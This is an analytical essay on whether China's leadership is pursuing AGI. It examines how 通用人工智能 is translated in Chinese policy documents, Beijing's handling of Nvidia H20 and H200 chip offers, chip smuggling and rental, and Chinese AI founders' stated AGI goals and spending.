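China's ministries and regulators showed little sign of having been told to pursue AGI. When MIIT, the industry ministry, made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, it listed the term alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. These projects called for data centres of only 1,024 chips. Meanwhile, the internet regulator, the CAC, "basically blocked" the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023 over concerns about the content they might produce for the public, according to Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* The leadership could have overruled the CAC if it had been in a hurry to reach AGI.

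Local governments showed more enthusiasm. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能. It planned to pool computing power across several cloud providers, create open training datasets and pay for research on large-model algorithms. The measures also called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). They promoted uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars as well. Two years later Shanghai divided its own programme into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organisation, opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.

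In December 2023 more than 120 enterprises entered Inner Mongolia's contest for innovative applications of 通用人工智能. Days later, over 300 teams took part in a national one in Wuhu, Anhui, where winners could qualify for provincial subsidies. Jamestown presents these events as a sign that AGI had gone from a distant prospect to a policy goal. They are better evidence for the modest translation of the term, because AGI did not exist in 2023. The contestants were presumably building on large language models, which were already on sale and were general compared with earlier AI.

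### The clause in the Five-Year Plan

The 2026 plan puts the phrase at the end of a sentence on new kinds of AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Chinese text: 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新,探索通用人工智能发展路径. The first half encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the disputed second half as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the goal as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as "artificial general intelligence". These two translations give English readers different impressions of what China had committed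 itself to.

Trivium is wrong on wording alone to call the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, because the 2017 plan has the same six characters. The 2026 Five-Year Plan is a more authoritative document, and one commenter on the LessWrong post argues that this matters because the plan affects the promotion of provincial leaders. But a promotion panel would have little to measure, since the plan gives no number for general AI. Where the drafters wanted results by 2030, they gave numbers, such as 500,000 new base stations for an upgraded 5G network and about 110 gigawatts of working nuclear power in Euclera's English translation.

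In the plan's box on frontier science, the entry on AI covers chips, basic software, model design, algorithms, data governance and security, but does not mention general AI. The later entry on brain science ends with a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Because "build" is firmer than "explore", this may be the plan's most concrete commitment to something like AGI, though it has no deadline. It also falls under neuroscience, a different approach from the large training runs that American companies expect to lead to AGI.

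Premier Li's work report, which sets the government's tasks for the year, left out the phrase. Costigan infers that officials see general AI as a longer-term interest that belongs in the five-year plan but is too remote for the annual report. Local follow-up so far is consistent with this. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year AI plan issued at the end of July, opens with the city's ambition to become a leader in AI innovation and applications. Its goals for 2030 include a core AI industry of more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90% for AI devices and agents, the same rate as in the national AI Plus programme.

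Xi himself spoke about human control of AI that month, at the World AI Conference, but such talk is a poor guide to whether he has changed his mind about AGI. Concern about control could mean that he expects very capable systems. ChinaTalk's Believer makes a similar argument about Chinese thinkers who warn of existential risk, on the grounds that people don't fear a technology they consider impossible. But the 2017 plan already called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, when officials were mostly thinking of cameras and speech recognition. It also listed 机器人异化, roughly the danger of robots becoming alienated from their makers, as a subject for international research.

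### What would settle the translation

Chinese scientists do use 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang et al., 2024), a review in a Chinese automation journal, follows the phrase with the English "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" and treats it as a future development beyond today's generative AI. Officials take advice from scientists like these, so an educated Chinese reader of the Five-Year Plan could reasonably think of AGI. But even the English term has no agreed threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the words don't imply superiority to humans at every task.

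An official definition of 通用人工智能 would be the best evidence of its meaning, and the only one on record, in the 2023 *People's Daily* article, supports "general-purpose AI". In June 2025 MIIT told its units to plan for both 通用大模型 (general large models) and 行业专用大模型 (models specialised for an industry). "General" there is the opposite of "specialised", as in the newspaper's explanation, and the sentence is about choosing the right model for a factory. Chinese also has a less ambiguous term for human-level AI, "strong AI". Gao Wen, who runs the Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, used it in *People's Daily* in February 2025, when he wrote of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". A State Council document that set "strong AI" as a goal, or defined 通用人工智能 by comparison with human ability, would settle most of the dispute.

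Funding is stronger evidence than wording, because ministries have to decide what they are buying. MIIT's 1,024-chip data centres were suited to developing ordinary large models. The largest announcement came in January 2025, when the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of AI finance over five years. Its chairman spoke of large models reshaping the world order, but the money was for a wide range of areas, including chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and drones. The Believer points out that the bank named computing centres as a priority, but the announcement didn't reserve any money for AGI.

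"General-purpose AI" is therefore the safer translation in documents from the central government, and "AGI" is right for the Beijing institute and for much scientific writing. The Five-Year Plan's clause is the hardest to translate. Chinese companies already sell AI that can do many tasks, so there would be no need to "explore" a path to it. The drafters probably meant something more advanced, but they didn't say how much more advanced.

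### Central goal or hedged mention

Jamestown's Matthew Johnson makes the fullest argument that AGI has become central to China's AI strategy. He argues that the 2017 plan made generalizable intelligence a research goal, Xi's 2018 speech presented frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power, and the provinces then tested AGI policies for the central government. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI, which Johnson takes as a tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable. MIIT's June meeting and AI Plus then tied frontier models to industrial policy and to a timetable running to 2035. On Johnson's account, leaders don't have to choose between spreading AI through the economy, which would bring growth and political legitimacy, and pursuing breakthroughs, which would bring control over the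 technology.

Johnson's evidence is weakest in the central texts. None of the passages he quotes from Xi contains 通用人工智能. He connects them to AGI through the official label "new-generation AI", which in the 2017 plan also covered drones and virtual reality. He reads MIIT's "general large models" as AGI, though the ministry was contrasting them with specialised models. The dates in AI Plus are for adoption. Its language about reshaping how people live and produce isn't clear evidence of an AGI goal either, because the 2017 plan opened by promising that AI would "profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Johnson also cites Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is certain and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but Wu runs Alibaba, so this is the company's view rather than the government's.

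Johnson leaves out the April 2023 Politburo readout, the one text in which the top leadership used the phrase, though it would have been better evidence than most of what he includes. His local evidence is stronger than his critics tend to acknowledge. The Beijing institute has pursued human-like general intelligence with public support since 2020, and the city's 2023 wording about exploring new paths reappeared almost unchanged in the national plan three years later. Central planners often borrow from local experiments, so this gives some support to his view that the provinces were preparing a national policy. He also expected "more prescriptive targets" for compute and model capability in the short run, but the Five-Year Plan, which came five months later, set no level of capability for general AI.

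Sheehan, Trivium and Costigan all start from the fact that China's leadership has published little about AGI. Costigan calls the signals "tellingly sparse" but thinks it matters that they exist, because they indicate that companies are allowed to talk about AGI, as DeepSeek's founder does, so long as it doesn't become China's only approach to AI. Trivium infers from the word "exploring" that Beijing is not convinced that current methods of scaling up models are the only route to general AI, and may not want to base national strategy on a contested concept. Sheehan points to AI Plus, which does not attribute the changes it promises to AGI and gives relatively little attention to frontier development. He quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat that "the next stage of generative AI isn't AGI" but "application scenarios".

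These readings fit the texts better, but they can read too much into the verb "explore". In Euclera's translation, the planners also promise to "explore" research prizes and longer grants for basic science, where the verb clearly doesn't express doubt that such prizes and grants exist. "Explore" often gives officials permission to try something before policy is settled. According to Triolo, the plan uses the same verb for building ultra-large computing clusters. A government that wanted to keep open the option of an AGI programme might well write both the AGI clause and the cluster clause, and a future plan could replace "explore" with "build".

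Trivium's suggestion about scaling has better support. The first half of the sentence lists several technologies besides language models, Beijing and Shanghai both gave prominence to embodied and brain-inspired research, and the plan mentions a "general intelligence system" in its section on the brain. On this evidence, China's leaders regard general AI as a research direction worth supporting by several routes, without a target date or priority access to the country's chips. They appear more interested in it than the phrase "application-first" suggests, but much less than Jamestown's phrase "top-priority project" implies.

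### Could the talk of applications be a cover?

Julian Gewirtz, a historian of China who served in the Biden administration, has asked whether the public focus on applications could be meant to hide an AGI effort. Sheehan considers the question reasonable and accepts that considerable resources could be going into such an effort. China would have a motive to hide it, because American officials who believed that China was racing to AGI would have a reason to tighten chip controls. When Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed the statement as an attempt to avoid alarming Washington.

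Official texts aren't enough to answer Gewirtz, because China might publish the same documents whether or not it had a secret programme. The difference would show up in the use of chips, electricity and people. A cluster to match xAI's in Memphis would have needed about 670,000 of Nvidia's H20s, more than a third of the weakened Nvidia chips that CSIS projected for China over 2024 and 2025. China's internet companies were competing for those chips and would have noticed the loss. Huawei's chips would be easier to hide. By DeepSeek's measure of their performance, about 170,000 Huawei 910Cs could do the same work. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ by 600,000, which is enough to hide such a cluster, and CSIS thinks that China could disguise its power use.

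Researchers are harder to hide. Most of the Chinese engineers who have trained leading models work for companies that compete publicly, and those companies were still separate at the end of 2026. A secret project could recruit from universities and military labs instead, but it would start without many of the people who know the work best.

Sheehan takes AI Plus's focus on applications as a sign that they probably remain the leadership's real priority. He compares documents like AI Plus to a "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and officials, investors and universities rush to serve it. Even parents consider it when deciding what their children should study. Leaders can't mobilise people this way for a goal they are hiding, and announcing a different priority would encourage the whole country to spend scarce chips, money and talent on that instead.

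The Party has run large projects in secret before, including the development of nuclear weapons and satellites in the 1950s and 1960s under the slogan "two bombs, one satellite". Xi still holds that effort up as a model of mobilisation, but ChinaTalk could find no sign in early 2025 that he had applied the model to AGI. The comparison is imperfect because the state already controlled the scientists and materials those projects required, whereas many of China's AI chips and much of its expertise are in private hands. A secret research programme of modest size is quite possible, but one large enough to count as AGI-oriented development would have had to take chips or people from companies that depend on both. CSIS warned that Americans might be late to learn of a breakthrough, so the lack of visible traces by the end of 2026 is better evidence about 2024 and 2025 than about recent months.

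### Two names for one dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the American account, reported by Axios and Reuters, both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters and The Express Tribune, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

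These accounts are compatible if Chinese negotiators accepted the American name during the talks and their government then preferred a plainer one in its own statement. That would fit the caution of the Five-Year Plan. But it is easy to accept the other side's label and just as easy not to repeat it, so the episode is weak evidence of what either government intends to build.

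## What has Beijing done when foreign chips were on offer?

Twice since 2025, Washington has let Nvidia sell China a chip it had banned, and both times Chinese officials told companies to hold back on buying them. These offers are the closest thing to a test of the chip-access claim, but the test is rough because neither chip was Nvidia's best and most of what outsiders know about Beijing's decisions comes from anonymous sources.

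### The H20 comes back and Beijing doesn't want it

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later to stop Nvidia from designing chips just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then made the weaker H20 for China. Washington banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, then promised in July to license them.

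By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 the internet regulator, the CAC, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* attributes the news of the order to the Financial Times and describes the CAC's aim as reducing reliance on American technology. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Beijing claimed that Chinese chips were now as capable as the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell.

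The claim was at least half true of the H20, which is good at running models but far weaker than Huawei's best chip at training them. Refusing it made it harder for Chinese companies to run models but reduced their training capacity only slightly. The refusal is therefore poor evidence about Beijing's AGI ambitions, since a government set on building AGI might also have refused the H20 because it wanted a better chip.

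### Eleven months of the H200

The H200 was a more serious offer than the H20. It is roughly six times as powerful, and no Chinese company made anything as good when President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Beijing seems not to have decided in advance how to respond. Officials held emergency meetings that month and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips to H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* cites a report by The Information that the NDRC and MIIT, the planning and industry ministries, also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for.

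The American rule followed on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption that the Commerce Department would refuse licences with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. It also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to those customers, and the Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. Independent testers had to check the chips' performance and security in the United States. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, the testing requirement meant they entered the United States on their way to China, which allowed Washington to collect the 25% charge as a tariff.

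At first, Beijing seemed likely to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. In January, Bloomberg's sources expected it to approve some imports within the quarter, and Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than 200,000 of the chips. In March, Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq*, 2026) reported that Beijing had given full approval, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was restarting production.

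The report of full approval was wrong or premature. By May, Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Reuters reporting in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Changes on the American side supposedly prompted the guidance, but Reuters could not establish what they were. As of mid-June, Beijing still had not approved imports, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026).

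Beijing then let companies buy a small number of foreign chips. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 in August but could use them only in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). In November, however, Reuters' sources said that some H200s had entered the mainland and that several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. The two accounts could both be right if Beijing relaxed its conditions after August.

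Most of the chips got no further than Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage there in November, awaiting Beijing's permission (carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The Trump administration, by contrast, approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data released by a House committee. Some commentary has wrongly treated these approvals as deliveries.

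Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, a price given by the Brazilian site iG, that would be about 90,000 chips, roughly the total for nine companies with 10,000 each. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia booked most of that in other quarters, it had not yet counted the chips as sold, or the two sources' figure is too high. The evidence for the small deliveries is therefore stronger than the evidence for the large stockpile.

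On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" H200 chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. American politics could be the reason. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a woman from Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, though he was soon reinstated. But Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped. By early December, when Huang appeared before a Senate committee, Washington was debating how much further to tighten controls.

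### Who may use foreign chips

Beijing is strictest where its own money or secrets are involved. In November 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources described guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Bresnick describes a looser instruction for data-centre operators in general to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

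The H200 plan of January 2026 followed the same pattern. It would have barred the chip from the armed forces, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, but let private companies buy it for commercial use. *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, Patria.cz's Czech summary of the Bloomberg report, explains that any barred body could still apply for an exception. It also points out that companies such as Alibaba sell computing services to state firms and government agencies, so a body that couldn't buy an H200 might still be able to rent one.

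By the summer, officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips, but were prepared to consider H200s for what Bresnick quotes as "advanced AI research and development". This decision supports the chip-access claim more than any other Beijing made. Officials had a limited number of good foreign chips to allow in, and they chose to put them into training new models. If they cared only about spreading existing AI through the economy, they might have reserved the foreign chips for running existing models instead.

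But anyone rationing H200s would save them for training, whatever the purpose of the models, because Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's at running models than at training them. The way officials divided the chips also doesn't suggest an AGI programme. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 200,000 of them could have made two clusters the size of xAI's in Memphis. Instead, each company got 10,000, a tenth of such a cluster, which kept several companies competing but gave none of them a chance of overtaking the Americans.

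### The same chips by other routes

While these officials were limiting legal imports, a team at the Ministry of State Security (MSS) was reportedly helping companies get chips illegally. According to Buckley and Barnes, the team has operated for at least two years and also collects intelligence on the chip industry and its suppliers.

The public evidence for the team's existence, its assignment and its part in smuggling comes entirely from unnamed foreign officials, some of whose governments have an interest in tighter controls. The minister, Chen Yixin, has repeatedly said publicly that the "anti-blockade struggle" is one of his ministry's key duties, but this could mean protecting Chinese research or catching foreign spies as easily as buying chips.

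There is better evidence that state bodies have wanted restricted chips. In 2024, New York Times reporters and C4ADS, a Washington research group, found procurement documents showing that more than a dozen state-affiliated bodies had bought restricted chips, according to Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. China does not regard such sales as illegal. Reuters later examined dozens of documents showing H200s in Chinese universities, laboratories and data centres before Washington allowed their sale. SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China* reports that one Beijing professor said openly that his laboratory had eight, which is enough to be useful to a university department but is weak evidence about national strategy.

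Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune opinion piece reprinted by ChinaTechNews, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress puts the smuggled share at a fifth. If China's total reaches 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, the figure given in the German investment article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a fifth would be 340,000, or about half of Epoch's estimate. Both numbers are far larger than the H200 imports Beijing has approved.

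Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was usually legal. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing rule that would have limited such rentals, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and did not replace it until November 2026.

#### Megaspeed

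The most disputed supplier of rented chips is Megaspeed. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, one of its backers. Buying chips for a data centre in Singapore didn't require an American licence at the time. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted some of its chips to China, which would be illegal.

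Separately, American officials allege that Alice Huang, the company's founder, worked with the MSS and passed on information about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). She has not responded to requests for comment, and Beijing denies the claims. Jensen Huang told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her confidential information.

A New York Times investigation in November 2026 also traced about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding through companies associated with her family or business partners, some of which had links to defence contractors. It drew on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies. DNA India's *Did China's spy agency run a 2-year campaign to smuggle Nvidia chips?* notes that the investigation did not establish that the Chinese military had used computing power from the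 data centres involved. Alibaba denies providing services to the military.

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had ties to China, and says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June of that year. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department had not, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the trade blacklist later that month.

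Even by its own account, Megaspeed was a large business built on supplying Chinese companies with chips they could not import. That shows strong commercial demand. The case would be evidence of the state's aims only if the contested allegations were true.

#### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November, the Commerce Department published a rule aimed at the renting of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other countries and territories. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The limit applies to the total across linked sites, so data centres can't avoid it by dividing the work among them, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

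The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 990 × 16, or 15,840 units, so roughly 750 of them reach the limit. That is less than 1% of the Memphis cluster and would be far too few for a leading training run. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the recipient is an American company. It exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, so ByteDance can still use rented chips to choose what people see on TikTok.

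The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Commerce had previously advised that its authority did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend that authority. Congress has not passed the bill. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the department has the power to impose all of the rule. If the rule survives, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress expects it to cut remote access roughly in half. Before the rule, remote access was going to supply about half of the compute that China would add in 2027.

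China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. This response can be compatible with Beijing having left chips in Hong Kong, because governments routinely protest against new export controls, and a ministry can object to losing a supply that it would like to phase out on its own schedule.

### Why turn chips away and seek them at the same time?

Self-reliance best explains Beijing's choices. It told companies not to buy the H20 when Huawei's chips could do much of the same work, allowed in small numbers of H200s for training, where Huawei was weakest, and told its own data centres to buy Chinese chips. Bresnick calls this a "portfolio approach", in which China builds up its own industry while its companies use American chips to stay close to the frontier. Smuggling and renting also fit this approach, because they provide compute without giving Nvidia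 a lasting place in the Chinese market.

Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips. Bresnick expects it to produce 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which together would have less than 1% of the computing capacity of its American competitors' output. If Huawei sells every chip it makes, a shipment of H200s doesn't reduce its sales this year, so Beijing must be worrying about later years. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will want more of them, and a Chinese chipmaker deciding whether to build another factory needs to know that it will have customers when the factory opens.

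Company orders also suggest that the policy is less firm than it looks. In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters sources cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies wanted the cards mainly for running models, the job for which Beijing prefers Chinese chips. The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, whose orders the CAC had told them to cancel a year earlier. Either Beijing had relaxed its policy, or the companies hoped it would. Nvidia warned that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, which gave them a reason to order more than they needed.

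One security fear is that the chips contain hidden functions. Chinese officials reportedly worried about this with the H200 because it had to pass through American territory, where someone could tamper with it. This would explain why the January plan kept the chip out of the armed forces and critical infrastructure. It is a less convincing reason to limit ByteDance to 10,000 chips, since a company that can safely use 10,000 in its training cluster can presumably use 100,000.

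The other fear is that Washington will cut off supply once Chinese companies depend on it. Beijing has good reason to think so. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it, while the H200 went on sale and then stopped shipping. Renting fits this explanation less well, because Chinese companies came to get nearly a quarter of their compute that way even though Washington could cut it off on its own. Chinese leaders may have seen rented chips as a temporary supplement, or they may never have made a decision about them.

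Beijing may have kept the chips in Hong Kong for so long to bargain with Washington. It could release them quickly in return for concessions such as better chips or lower tariffs, and holding them put pressure on Nvidia, which has lobbied hard for looser controls. Engadget's report that changes on the American side prompted Beijing's guidance would also fit this explanation. But there is little sign of a bargain. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's readout of the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not mention chips. The two sides could have discussed them privately, so the omission is only weak evidence against bargaining.

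The last possibility is that China's leaders turned down the chips because they don't believe AGI is close. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, finds the Hong Kong stockpile puzzling. He takes it to mean that Beijing does not consider short-term advantages decisive and trusts its ability to replace American chips in the medium term. The stockpile's size supports his reading. If the reported number is right, the chips had about as much processing power as six Memphis clusters, or 35% of the total China was expected to have by the end of the year. A government that thought AGI might arrive in 2027 or 2028 would hardly have left that much processing power in storage to protect Huawei's future sales.

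Elmgren's inference is only about timing, however. The refusals are good evidence that China's leaders are not in a hurry to reach AGI, but weak evidence about whether they want it at all. If Xi believed that AGI was possible and enormously important but fifteen years away, he would want a Chinese chip industry that could survive fifteen years of American restrictions. He might give up some training capacity now to get it, and so act much as Beijing has.

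They also count against the scarcity explanation, which predicts that China would buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell, even at Huawei's expense. Alibaba and ByteDance behaved roughly that way, but their government did not. The industrial account comes closest to explaining what the government did. Beijing was more restrictive than most of the rival accounts predict, since it did not let in enough chips to meet even ordinary commercial demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

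### What a second-best offer can't reveal

Beijing might still accept unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips. The H200 is only moderately more powerful than Huawei's 910C, while the B200 is about three times as powerful. A government might well give up the H200's advantage to help its own industry but find the B200's much harder to turn down.

The terms would be different as well. Washington capped H200 shipments to China at half of American sales, which ensured that China would have fewer of them than America, and American companies could also buy better chips that China could not. Large numbers of H200s would have helped Chinese laboratories follow the Americans more closely, but offered little prospect of reaching AGI first. If China's leaders see little value in reaching AGI second, they could reasonably decide that H200s were not worth a delay to their own chip industry and still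 want chips that might let them get there first.

Better chips might also make Beijing more protective. If Nvidia were further ahead, Chinese companies would be less likely to choose Huawei and would lose more if Washington changed its mind again. Leaders who cared most about self-reliance would therefore have more reason to refuse a B200 than an H200. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't settle which consideration would win, because the chips on offer in both years were only moderately tempting.

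The H200 case also does not show whether a striking Chinese model would change leaders' minds. A company would have had to train such a model on a large number of the chips, and Beijing's import policy prevented that. The 10,000 chips that some companies did get had been in use for only a few months by November.

A proper test would need an offer of the best chips with no cap, on terms Beijing expected to last for years, and nobody in Washington is proposing such an offer. In November 2026 Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia might be able to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

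## What would Chinese AI companies do with more chips?

Companies, not ministries, train China's leading AI models. If foreign chips ever change the state's goals, the change will probably start with a company whose model impresses China's leaders or whose founder persuades them. How likely that is depends on whether the founders mean what they say about AGI, what they would do with more chips, and whether the leaders listen to them.

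### Founders who want AGI, and some who don't

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has made the strongest commitment to AGI. In May 2026, while raising outside money for the first time, he told investors that AGI was a primary goal and came ahead of short-term revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. In July, apparent minutes of his four-hour meeting with investors leaked. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that they are genuine. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that he suspended his next funding round partly out of frustration over the leak, which suggests the minutes were not entirely forged.

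According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang calls AGI the "main quest" in the minutes and expects to reach it with AI that helps to build AI. In a translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, he says that the first test of a new model is whether DeepSeek's own staff find it useful, because a useful model speeds up work on the next one. Continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, is still missing, and Liang admits that nobody has found a method that works. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang expects reasoning to be followed by agents, continual learning, a self-evolving "singularity" and finally robots. This is far more ambitious than the definition of AGI that Asia Society heard from Chinese labs.

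Other founders have made similar statements with less detail. In early 2025 ChinaTalk quoted Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, and Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) said his company was doing research related to superintelligence. Alibaba's Eddie Wu makes a commercial case for AGI. He expects it to have more than 80% of human capabilities, and since wages make up half of world GDP, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry.

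Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, said that the best AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to achieve it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expects AI to go much further but thinks companies can't postpone practical work for a distant future, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says AGI is discussed less in China than in America and names only Liang and Wu as exceptions, which is too few given what the founders of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have said.

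Interest in self-improving AI spread beyond the start-ups in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. According to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), major policymakers were in the audience.

### What they spend their money on

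Founders have a reason to talk about AGI when they are raising money, so their spending is a better guide to what they want. Liang's spending is consistent with what he says. He put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a round of just over 50 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, all but one of the outside investors gave up voting rights, and they accepted a five-year lock-up. In the minutes, Liang says DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products last year because it was putting so little effort into them. His fallback, if progress stopped, is for the company to live on selling access to its existing models.

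Alibaba's spending is harder to interpret, because the company rents computing power to other businesses and would need new data centres even if Wu had no interest in AGI. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion a year earlier, with the increase going mainly to cloud computing and data centres. In May, Wu suggested that Alibaba could exceed the 380 billion yuan it had promised to invest over three years.

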